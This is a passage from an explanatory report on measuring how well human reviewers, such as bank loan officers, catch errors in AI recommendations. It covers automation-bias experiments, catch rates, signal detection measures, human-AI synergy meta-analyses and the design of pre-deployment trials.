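Now the developer improves the model so that it is wrong in only 3 per cent of cases. The same check saves 0.03 × 0.5 × €600 = €9, which is less than it costs, so a sensible officer stops checking. Over 1,000 files, the old model made 50 mistakes and the officer caught 25, leaving 25 wrong decisions. The new model makes 30 mistakes and the officer catches none, leaving 30 wrong decisions, five more than before.

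The bank is still better off on these figures. It used to lose €15,000 to wrong decisions and spend €10,000 on checks, and now it loses €18,000 in total. Whether the change is acceptable depends on whose losses the €600 includes. If it covers only the bank's losses, and a wrong decision costs the applicant another €200 on average, a check of the new model saves €12 and is worth doing after all.

Officers may also value checking differently from the bank. If a missed error brings the officer only €100 worth of trouble, checking even the old model is worth €2.50 to the officer and takes €10 of effort. The officer also has to estimate the model's error rate from experience. If errors fall at random, a model that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases has about a 13 per cent chance of getting forty files in a row right, and one that is wrong in 3 per cent has about a 30 per cent chance. Errors that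 nobody notices make the model's record look even better.

Officers don't do this arithmetic for every file, and habit or professional pride may keep them checking when it isn't worthwhile. But the arithmetic shows why even reviewers who aren't lazy or biased find rare errors hard to catch. Officers would have reason to start checking again if they knew where the model fails, which is much more useful to them than knowing how often it fails overall. For example, if an officer knows that the model is wrong in one in five files that contain a medical letter, checking such a file saves 0.2 × 0.5 × €600 = €60 on average.

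### Shaw and Nave's experiments on "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave studied what people do when an AI's answer is available on request. Participants worked on seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

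A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside the puzzles, and participants could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions assigned it at random to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short rationale.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others opened the chatbot for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

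Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender": adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people use a tool but keep reasoning for themselves. They also propose counting AI as a "System 3" alongside Kahneman's two systems of thinking, though their results don't depend on that label.

The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. People without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, so many participants would probably have given them without it. A fairer test is to compare the percentage of puzzles people solved with and without the chatbot, as the table does. The last two columns include puzzles for which participants never opened the chatbot.

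| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation helps. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. Among people who opened the chatbot, the incentives and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers that they rejected from 20 to 42 per cent. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

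Even so, they accepted most of the wrong answers they saw. The bonus and feedback also improved people's unaided reasoning, so a wrong chatbot answer still cost them about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for the unpaid group. (Each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so this comparison is rough.)

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Banks could pay for accuracy, but they could rarely give such feedback, least of all on refused applications, because they never learn whether those applicants would have repaid.

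In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, the closest any of the three experiments came to a heavy workload. Without the chatbot, time pressure cut correct answers from 47 to 33 per cent. But it did not make people follow wrong advice more often. They did so 72 per cent of the time under pressure and 75 per cent of the time without it.

When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found more surrender under time pressure, but the estimate was very imprecise. People under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer also usually failed to replace it with the right one. The evidence that time pressure makes people reason badly is stronger than the evidence that it makes them defer to the AI.

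Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from final answers, so a participant who worked through a puzzle and made the same tempting mistake as the chatbot would count as having surrendered. Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, the experiments don't show how people handle rare errors, which the cost-benefit account suggests are harder to catch. The participants had no file to examine and no duty to review anything. They chose when to ask for help, whereas the loan officer sees "refuse" on every such file.

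### When research makes a reviewer surer of a wrong answer

An officer who does open the file may still read it one-sidedly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and favour information that fits what one already believes. An officer who starts from "refuse" notices the three empty months more than the four good years.

Recchia and colleagues encountered this problem while studying scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI models more capable than themselves. In their first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to an OpenAI chatbot for as long as they liked, and took about seven minutes per question. They got 71 per cent of the answers right, but would have got 75 per cent right by accepting the chatbot's answer every time.

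Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This group did better on the questions that the model got wrong, but not overall. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison on those questions, so it needs repeating.

The second experiment gave people much better conditions for checking the AI's answers. The researchers hired 106 British-based freelancers who had done well on a trial version, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial probability, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time.

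After their research, the freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when it was right, so the research had some value. But they finished with 74 per cent correct, about what they would have scored by accepting every GPT-4 answer without research. A second group of freelancers, who also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, scored 73 per cent. Later participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

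Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. For example, someone who looks up a Lojban word and finds that GPT-4 translated it correctly may conclude that the whole sentence is right and miss a mistake in the grammar.

This is an interpretation, because the experiment measured probabilities, not what people were trying to find. The questions were hard for non-experts, and online sources may have misled them whatever they believed at the start. A large group who did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer would help to separate the two explanations. Ten people did work without AI. They averaged 73 per cent, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers, but the group was too small to settle the question.

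### Reasoning towards a wrong override

Careful thought can also lead a reviewer to reject a good recommendation. Suppose the officer does open the shopkeeper's credit record and finds the three loans she left off the form. The officer then spends twenty minutes finding reasons for the answer that felt right at first: the form is confusing, the shopkeeper has always paid on time, and her busy season is about to start. Each point is reasonable, but she still cannot afford a fourth loan.

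Professionals seem to do this too. Almog cites a bail court study in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. He also cites research in which radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing an AI's predictions, partly because they were overconfident in their own readings.

The cost-benefit calculation therefore also needs to include the errors that reviewers introduce by overturning correct recommendations. In the example with the older model, checking 1,000 files caught 25 errors. If the officer also overturned 2 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, the checks would create 19 new errors, for a net gain of only six. At €600 per error, the benefit would be €3.60 per file, while each check costs €10.

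Reviewers may also reject good advice for reasons unconnected with the case. Almog asked 220 people in the United States to identify 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories. After giving an initial answer for each image, participants saw a recommendation from an AI they knew to be 85 per cent accurate, and could switch to it. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to hear whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half also knew that the researcher would use the call to compare their use of the AI with other people's.

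Expecting that comparison changed people's choices. When the AI disagreed with them, the control group switched to its answer 79 per cent of the time, and the observed group did so about 7 percentage points less often. The observed group's final accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.2 per cent. Almog roughly estimates that when people rejected the AI's answer because of the call, their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time. A loan officer who worries about seeming to approve whatever the AI recommends could make the same mistake, though a manager's audit of loan decisions is very different from a call with a stranger about blurred images.

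### What response times and logs can reveal

Banks can't observe an officer's reasoning directly, so they may rely on what the software records, such as how long the officer spent on a file, which documents they opened and whether they changed their mind.

A very short decision time can show that a reviewer didn't read the evidence in full, since nobody reads a two-page hospital letter in four seconds. But a quick decision may be a good one, because some files are clear. In the model that Forst and Glöckner tested, decision time depends on how long it takes to form a coherent picture from the evidence, so extra information can speed up a decision if it all agrees.

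Long times are harder to interpret, because a slow answer can be a sign of difficulty instead of care. In Almog's experiment, each additional 10 seconds that people spent on their first answer, before seeing the AI's advice, was associated with accuracy about 2 percentage points lower, even after he controlled for how blurred the image was and who was viewing it. The result may not carry over to lending, since more time with a loan file may turn up new information, such as a letter, while more time with a blurred image adds little.

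Participants who expected the researcher to discuss their use of the AI accepted its advice less often, but they did not take significantly more or less time to decide. A manager who measured only decision time would have missed this change.

The length of an AI conversation can mislead in the same way. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help, and found that participants who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right. This may be because people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer, so long conversations tended to be about the questions they found hard. The researchers did not find the same pattern in their own experiment.

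A log of opened documents is most useful for showing what the officer did not open. If the officer never opened the hospital letter and nobody told them about it, it cannot have influenced the decision. If they did open it, the log doesn't show whether they read it, understood it or searched it for reasons to refuse. The freelancers who researched each question for 20 minutes would have logged extensive research even on the questions where they became more confident in a wrong answer.

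The bank has to record the officer's judgement before showing the recommendation if it wants to see whether the officer changes their mind. Almog designed his experiment this way because, when people see the advice first and agree with it, nobody can tell whether it influenced them. Asking for a first judgement also makes reviewers think before accepting the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing, so it may change the reasoning the bank wants to observe. If an officer moves from "grant" to "refuse" after seeing the score, the recommendation probably had an effect, but the bank needs to know the correct answer to tell whether that effect was good.

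## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The bank needs a set of cases with known answers to find out whether officers' decisions were right, because records of what officers opened and how long they took cannot show this. For each case, it must record whether the model's recommendation was right and whether the officer accepted it.

Suppose the bank tests its officers on 1,000 loan applications of this kind. The model recommends "grant" or "refuse", and the officers must choose one or the other. The model is wrong in 80 cases. The officers override it 60 times: 32 when it is wrong and 28 when it is right.

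| | Officer accepts | Officer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation wrong | 48 (missed errors) | 32 (caught errors) | 80 |
| Recommendation right | 892 | 28 (new errors) | 920 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The table yields three basic measures:

- Catch rate = caught errors ÷ all wrong recommendations = 32 ÷ 80 = 40 per cent
- False override rate = correct recommendations overridden ÷ all correct recommendations = 28 ÷ 920 = 3 per cent
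- Final accuracy = correct final decisions ÷ all decisions = (32 + 892) ÷ 1,000 = 92.4 per cent

The model alone would have been right in 92 per cent of cases. The officers caught two in every five of its errors but raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more than eleven to one, so overriding even 3 per cent of the correct ones cancels most of the benefit of catching errors.

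A net gain of four decisions could also be luck. If each override were a coin toss, 32 or more of the 60 would be right about 35 per cent of the time. The catch rate is uncertain too. Because it is based on only 80 errors, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 30 to 51 per cent.

With only two options, an officer who overrides a wrong recommendation always ends up with the right answer. If the officer could also offer a smaller loan, some overrides would replace one wrong answer with another, so the bank would have to count the errors officers noticed separately from the errors they corrected.

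### Why agreement rates and trust scores are not enough

The officers agreed with the model in 94 per cent of cases. That figure is easy to collect because no one needs to know the right answers, but for the same reason it is a poor measure of the quality of the review. With the same rate of agreement, final accuracy could have been anywhere from 86 per cent, if all 60 overrides had overturned correct recommendations, to 98 per cent, if all 60 had corrected errors.

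Trust questionnaires produce a single score for how reliable a person thinks the system is overall. An officer may have good reason to give the model nine out of ten, since it is usually right, but the score doesn't show whether the officer would notice any of the 80 errors. Another officer may distrust the model and still accept its answers to avoid the paperwork.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. They conclude that trust ratings, confidence ratings, agreement rates and the share of decisions people switch after seeing the advice don't necessarily show whether reliance was appropriate. A survey can still help a bank find out why its catch rate is low. Officers may report, for example, that they fear blame for overrides.

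### Using the reviewer's first answer

The outcome table doesn't show how the officers came to miss 48 errors. They may have had the right answer and given it up, or they may have made the same mistake as the model. To separate these, the bank can ask officers to record a decision before they see the recommendation. Suppose it did so in the same test:

| First answer | Recommendation | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
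|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 780 | 780 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 112 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that use the middle rows, where the officer and the model at first disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the model's recommendation when their first answer is wrong and the recommendation is correct. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it is right and the recommendation is wrong.

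- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and a correct recommendation = 112 ÷ 140 = 80 per cent
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases with a right first answer and a wrong recommendation = 32 ÷ 50 = 64 per cent

The officers therefore gave up a right answer in 18 of the 48 missed errors. In the other 30, they never had the right answer. Encouraging officers to stand by their judgement might prevent some of the 18 misses, but not the other 30, where they need better information or more skill.

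Researchers disagree about whether those 30 cases are over-reliance. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments used a traditional definition that counts every acceptance of a wrong recommendation. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. That rule is sensible for studying influence, but it is risky for a bank to report only relative self-reliance, which is 64 per cent here. That figure leaves out applicants whom both the officer and the model wrongly refuse, even though they have still lost the loan. The catch rate of 40 per cent includes them.

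Both measures also require officers to give an answer before they see the recommendation, which they may never do in their normal work. If a bank's everyday screen shows the recommendation immediately, the bank should expect everyday results to differ from those of a two-step test.

### Ability to spot errors and willingness to override

A low catch rate can mean reviewers can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or that they can but hesitate to override them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating these two causes with signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people distinguish signal from noise.

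The theory assumes that each file makes the officer suspect, to some degree, that the recommendation is wrong. This suspicion is stronger on average when the recommendation is wrong, but some correct recommendations look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The officer overrides the recommendation when the suspicion passes a certain threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the averages, and positive when the officer demands more evidence than that before overriding. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, which for overrides become:

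- d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)
- c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and smaller proportions become negative. In the bank's test, z(0.40) is about −0.25 and z(0.030) is about −1.87. These values give a d′ of about 1.62 and a c of about 1.06.

With a d′ of 1.62, these officers would pick out the wrong recommendation about 87 per cent of the time if shown one wrong and one right recommendation side by side. But errors are rare and the officers see one file at a time, so they need strong evidence before an override is likely to be correct.

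The bank could try to change either number. Officers become more sensitive when they get information that helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones, such as the hospital letter, a list of the model's weak spots or practice on its past mistakes. The criterion depends more on how much work and risk an override creates for the officer, so the bank could cut the paperwork, put the authority to override in writing or stop penalising officers whose overrides turn out wrong. The next table shows what the theory predicts if the bank changes only one number.

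| | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 80) | Correct recommendations overridden (of 920) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers as tested | 1.62 | 1.06 | 32 | 28 | 92.4% |
| More willing to override | 1.62 | 0.50 | 50 | 87 | 88.3% |
| Better at spotting errors | 2.50 | 1.06 | 46 | 10 | 95.6% |

If officers only become more willing to override, they catch 18 more errors but also overturn 59 more correct recommendations. A campaign urging them to challenge the model would therefore raise the catch rate but make the bank's decisions less accurate. Better information would help officers catch more errors and overturn fewer correct recommendations.

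These predictions assume that the officer's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of loan files. The formulas also fail for an officer who catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. Analysts usually add half a case to the number caught and one to the total, so that eight out of eight becomes 8.5 out of 9. Each officer will see few errors in a test, so it is safer to calculate d′ and c for a team than to use them to rank its members.

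Benk and Miller show that people can make different kinds of mistakes even when their overall accuracy is similar. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity, which is the ability to tell sets with the theme from sets without it. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, while those who got only the tools needed about as much as people working alone. In lending, a similar change might lead reviewers to wrongly refuse more loans and wrongly grant fewer, without changing the total number of errors.

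A lower threshold can be right, however. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with a warning system does best with two thresholds for seeing a problem, a lower one after an alarm and a higher one without an alarm. Benk and Miller's participants also judged only 20 word sets each, so the experiment is better evidence that thresholds can move than of how far they would move at a bank.

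### Person alone, AI alone and both together

The officers' first answers were right in 50 of the cases where the model was wrong and 780 of those where it was right, or 83 per cent overall. The model alone was right in 92 per cent of cases, and the officers and the model together in 92.4 per cent. The comparison is rough because people may try less hard on a first answer when they know that help is coming than they would if working unaided.

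A supplier could truthfully advertise that its model improves officers' accuracy by more than nine points. The same figures show that the officers improve the model's accuracy by less than half a point. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone:

gain = (accuracy together − accuracy of the better one alone) ÷ accuracy of the better one alone

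For the bank, this is (92.4 − 92) ÷ 92, or about 0.4 per cent. A positive result is synergy in Gaube and colleagues' sense.

Synergy, where people with AI outperform the better of the two alone, is uncommon in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which divides the difference in performance by its standard deviation so that researchers can pool results from different tasks. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose from fixed options, as a loan officer does.

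People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. In judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the view that reviewers need knowledge of the case that the model lacks. A bank whose model is better than its reviewers overall might therefore find that the two together outperform either alone only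 in some files, such as those with medical letters. It should also compare the scores of the model, the reviewers and the two together for each type of file.

Later evidence has not clearly overturned the average loss. Recchia and colleagues note that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which hinted that the losses might be shrinking. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found a loss when they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, in an analysis restricted to generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by a similar margin to before (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

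Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person added anything. The newer analysis also needs some caution because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and call for larger independent audits.

Both averages may understate how well reviewers do when they have a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and only ten papers included conditions that gave participants feedback on the right answers. Results with feedback were somewhat better on average (0.12, against −0.17 without it), though neither figure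 was clearly different from zero.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its recommendations. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), though that estimate is very uncertain. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies may account for the difference. An organisation could test whether feedback helps by following its reviewers over several weeks instead of one afternoon.

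### A favourable case: default judgments in Los Angeles

Courts in the United States often rule for a creditor because the debtor never responds to the lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles as many as 30,000 requests a year for these default judgments in debt cases. Its lawyers have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the creditor's request. It found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

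They then built an assistant that uses a large language model to check seven requirements. It marks each one "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and links its answer to the relevant lines in the court file. In a randomised trial, 66 law students took 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each. Half of the students used the assistant. They were right 5.3 percentage points more often than the other half and took about 26 per cent less time per requirement.

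The researchers also scored the assistant by itself, which makes the three-way comparison possible. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88 | 92 | 93 |
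| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Sworn declaration | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |

The assistant was better than the students on all seven requirements, but the students and the assistant together scored highest on six of them. Vaccaro and colleagues would expect review to lower accuracy in this situation. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they sometimes accepted a wrong answer on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

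The improvement over the assistant alone is much less certain than the improvement over the students alone. It was one to three percentage points on those six requirements, and Worledge and colleagues did not show it to be statistically significant. With 204 case reviews in each group, one point is about two reviews.

The design probably helped. A student who reads that the last payment was on a certain date can click through to the sentence in the complaint and check it in seconds, instead of searching some 55 pages. The loan officer has no similar way to check a score of 38. The students also had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and the court's own lawyers had neither. Those conditions helped the unaided students too, so the assistant might make a larger difference in the court's daily work. But tired lawyers might also check its citations less carefully. Worledge and colleagues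 are planning a year-long study at the court to find out.

### When some errors cost more than others

An accuracy score counts all mistakes equally. Worledge and colleagues avoided this by sorting defects by severity. Unaided students caught 8 of the 11 defects serious enough to block a judgment, and assisted students caught 9. Unaided students caught 11 of the 18 defects that should have reduced the amount, and assisted students caught 17. The numbers are small, but a court can learn more from them about the harm to debtors than from an average across all seven requirements.

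The bank can make two kinds of mistake, wrong refusals and wrong grants. An officer who overrides a correct refusal creates a wrong grant, so review can reduce one kind and increase the other. Suppose the model's 80 errors are 50 wrong refusals and 30 wrong grants. The officers correct 26 of the wrong refusals, but they also turn 24 correct refusals into grants. They correct 6 of the wrong grants and turn 4 correct grants into refusals.

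| | Model alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 28 |
| Wrong grants | 30 | 48 |
| All errors | 80 | 76 |

The total number of errors barely changes, but review has removed 22 wrong refusals and added 18 wrong grants. This is an improvement if a wrong refusal does more than about 82 per cent as much harm as a wrong grant (18 ÷ 22). An applicant who needs the money for a van and a bank that has to write off the loan may well disagree about the relative harm, so the bank should decide how to weigh the two errors before it sees the results, and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable weights.

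Costs also determine how willing officers should be to override. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold from how common errors are, how well the person can detect them and what each outcome costs. In the simplest version, where only mistakes carry a cost, the best criterion for the officers is:

c = ln[(correct recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)] ÷ d′

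If both mistakes are equally bad, this gives ln(920 ÷ 80) ÷ 1.62, or about 1.5. The officers' criterion was 1.06, so by this standard they overrode the model too readily, even though they looked reluctant to do so. Even at the ideal criterion, they would reach only about 93 per cent accuracy, one percentage point above the model alone.

If a missed error does twice as much harm as a false override, the best criterion is about 1.08, almost exactly the one the officers already use. If it does ten times as much harm, the best criterion falls to about 0.09. The officers would then catch about 61 of the 80 errors and overturn about 170 correct recommendations. Accuracy would drop to 81 per cent, but total harm would be almost 30 per cent lower than with their present criterion. A hospital screening for a dangerous but treatable disease might accept that many false overrides to catch more errors,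 but a bank probably would not.

### When the right answer is unknown or disputed

All these measures need a right answer to compare with, but the bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. It can therefore count the loans that were repaid after an officer overrode a refusal, but not the wrong refusals that officers missed, so it can't calculate the catch rate. Repayment is also an imperfect test of whether a decision was right, because a borrower may default after an accident no officer could have foreseen.

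One solution is to have experts decide the right answers for a sample of files. The experts get more time than the officers have and do not see the recommendation. The bank can then use these files in a trial or as seeded cases in daily work. Past decisions are a poor substitute because they contain the mistakes that the test is meant to find. Worledge and colleagues therefore ignored the court's rulings and had three trained law students assess each case independently. They used the majority answer for each requirement.

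Experts disagree too, and simple agreement can make them look more consistent than they are. On the balance of the debt, pairs of assessors gave the same answer 92 per cent of the time. But most files met the requirement, so two people who usually ticked "Satisfied" would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

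The kappa for this requirement was 0.50, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 84 per cent. The assessors' actual agreement was only halfway between that figure and 100 per cent.

Because the model rarely errs, even a few mistakes in the answer key can distort the measured catch rate. Suppose 2 per cent of the bank's 1,000 "right answers" are wrong, at random. About 18 correct recommendations would then be counted as errors. The officers would rightly accept nearly all of them, so their measured catch rate would fall from 40 to about 33 per cent even though they had done nothing differently. Before drawing conclusions about its officers, the bank should have someone re-examine every file where they disagree with the answer key, along with a sample of the others.

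Adding more assessors won't resolve disagreements about values. Two experts may agree on every fact in the decorator's file and still differ on whether it is fair to count three months of illness against an applicant. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection theory can cover unfair recommendations as well as inaccurate ones, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whose standard should apply in law, since it is unclear whether a deployer's reviewers must follow the developer's interpretation of fairness. If the standard is unsettled or changes over time, it is hard to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to the system.

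The bank can still calculate the catch rate for files on which the experts agree, and report how many files it left out. For the disputed files, it can score the officers separately under each standard the experts defend. If the officers do well under one standard and badly under another, the bank has to decide which one it wants them to apply before it can call their decisions errors.

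## Running a trial before deployment

Before a bank lets its loan model influence real decisions, it can run a trial that compares officers who see the model's recommendations with officers who don't. The bank follows these steps in a fixed order: it runs the model silently on real applications, chooses the cases for the trial, recruits the officers who will do the work, reproduces their time pressure, decides at random who sees recommendations, and writes down in advance what result would count as success.

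### The silent run

In a silent run, the model produces a recommendation for every incoming application, and the software stores it without showing it to the officers, who work as usual. After a few weeks the bank has two answers for each file, the model's and the officer's. It can send its experts the files where the two differ, along with a sample of the files where they agree, because both may be wrong.

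The run also exposes practical faults. For example, the model may misread income figures because the bank stores them in an unusual format, or return its score after the officer has closed the file.

A silent run can't show whether the recommendations help anyone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and how its advice affects people's decisions. A tool can do well on one without doing well on the next. The review concludes that the risk scores used in criminal courts, mostly in the United States, have real predictive power but have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

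The bank should keep storing the hidden recommendations once the trial begins, so that it can see how officers without the model decide the files that the model gets wrong. If they decide 60 per cent of those files correctly, and officers who see the model's advice decide only 40 per cent correctly, the advice has led officers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The catch rate of 40 per cent could not show this by itself.

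### Cases, officers and working conditions

The trial files should be a run of consecutive applications, or a random sample, so that the model errs about as often as it will in use. If it is wrong in 5 per cent of applications, an officer who reviews 200 files will see about ten errors. Adding extra errors to the files would probably lead officers to catch a larger share in the trial than at work, because officers who keep finding errors learn that checking is worthwhile. The bank can collect more errors more safely by using more officers and more files. Forty officers reviewing 200 files each would see about 400 errors in total.

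The officers in the trial should be the people who will use the model, and the bank should pick them at random instead of asking for volunteers, who may be unusually keen. Published trials often fall short of this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used hypothetical cases. The median trial had 89 participants, who made 28 decisions each, which would take a loan officer with ninety seconds per file 42 minutes.

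The trial should also include those ninety seconds and the usual queue, targets and interruptions. If an override takes one click in the trial but twenty minutes of paperwork on the job, officers will override more often in the trial than they will after deployment. They may also reject more of the AI's advice, as Almog's participants did, if they expect someone to compare their use of it with their colleagues'. The bank should therefore promise not to rank individuals.

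Starting with past applications is safer because no applicant can lose a loan as a result of the trial. Experts can also establish the right answers beforehand. However, the officers know that their decisions won't affect anyone, so they may take less care or more risks than they would with a real applicant. A bank that gets good results on past applications can then run a smaller trial on live ones.

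### Randomising cases or officers

The bank should choose at random which decisions are made with the model's recommendations. It can randomise by case, so that each officer sees the recommendation on some files and not on others, or by officer, so that some officers always see it and the rest never do.

Randomising cases needs fewer people than randomising officers. Each officer works both with and without the model, so differences in skill between officers largely cancel out. But officers remember what they have seen. For example, an officer might see a "refuse" recommendation on several files with gaps in income, then judge the next file with a gap more severely than before, even though it has no recommendation. The bank records this as an unaided decision, although the model has influenced it.

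Decisions on the files with recommendations are affected too. An officer who sees the model's advice on half the files gets half the exposure that officers will have after deployment, so habits such as over-reliance develop less fully.

Wang and Baiocchi calculated how far this can distort the results under three simple models of behaviour. People may follow an AI more often the more they use it (growing automation bias), follow it less after seeing its mistakes (alert fatigue), or learn to tell its good advice from its bad (calibrated reliance). For growing automation bias in a very long trial, the error in the estimated benefit is:

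error = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

Here p is the share of cases with a recommendation, a is the AI's accuracy, and b is how much more often people follow the AI after long, constant use than at first. If half the cases have recommendations, the AI is right 92 per cent of the time and b is 10 percentage points, the error is −0.5 × 0.84 × 0.10 = −0.042. The trial would understate the AI's long-run benefit by about four percentage points.

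Growing automation bias makes the AI more useful here because these imaginary officers follow right and wrong advice equally often, so deferring more raises their accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. At first, most of the advice that real officers reject may be wrong. They could then lose accuracy as they defer more, and the trial would overstate the benefit. Randomising cases under alert fatigue also makes the AI look better than it will be in constant use.

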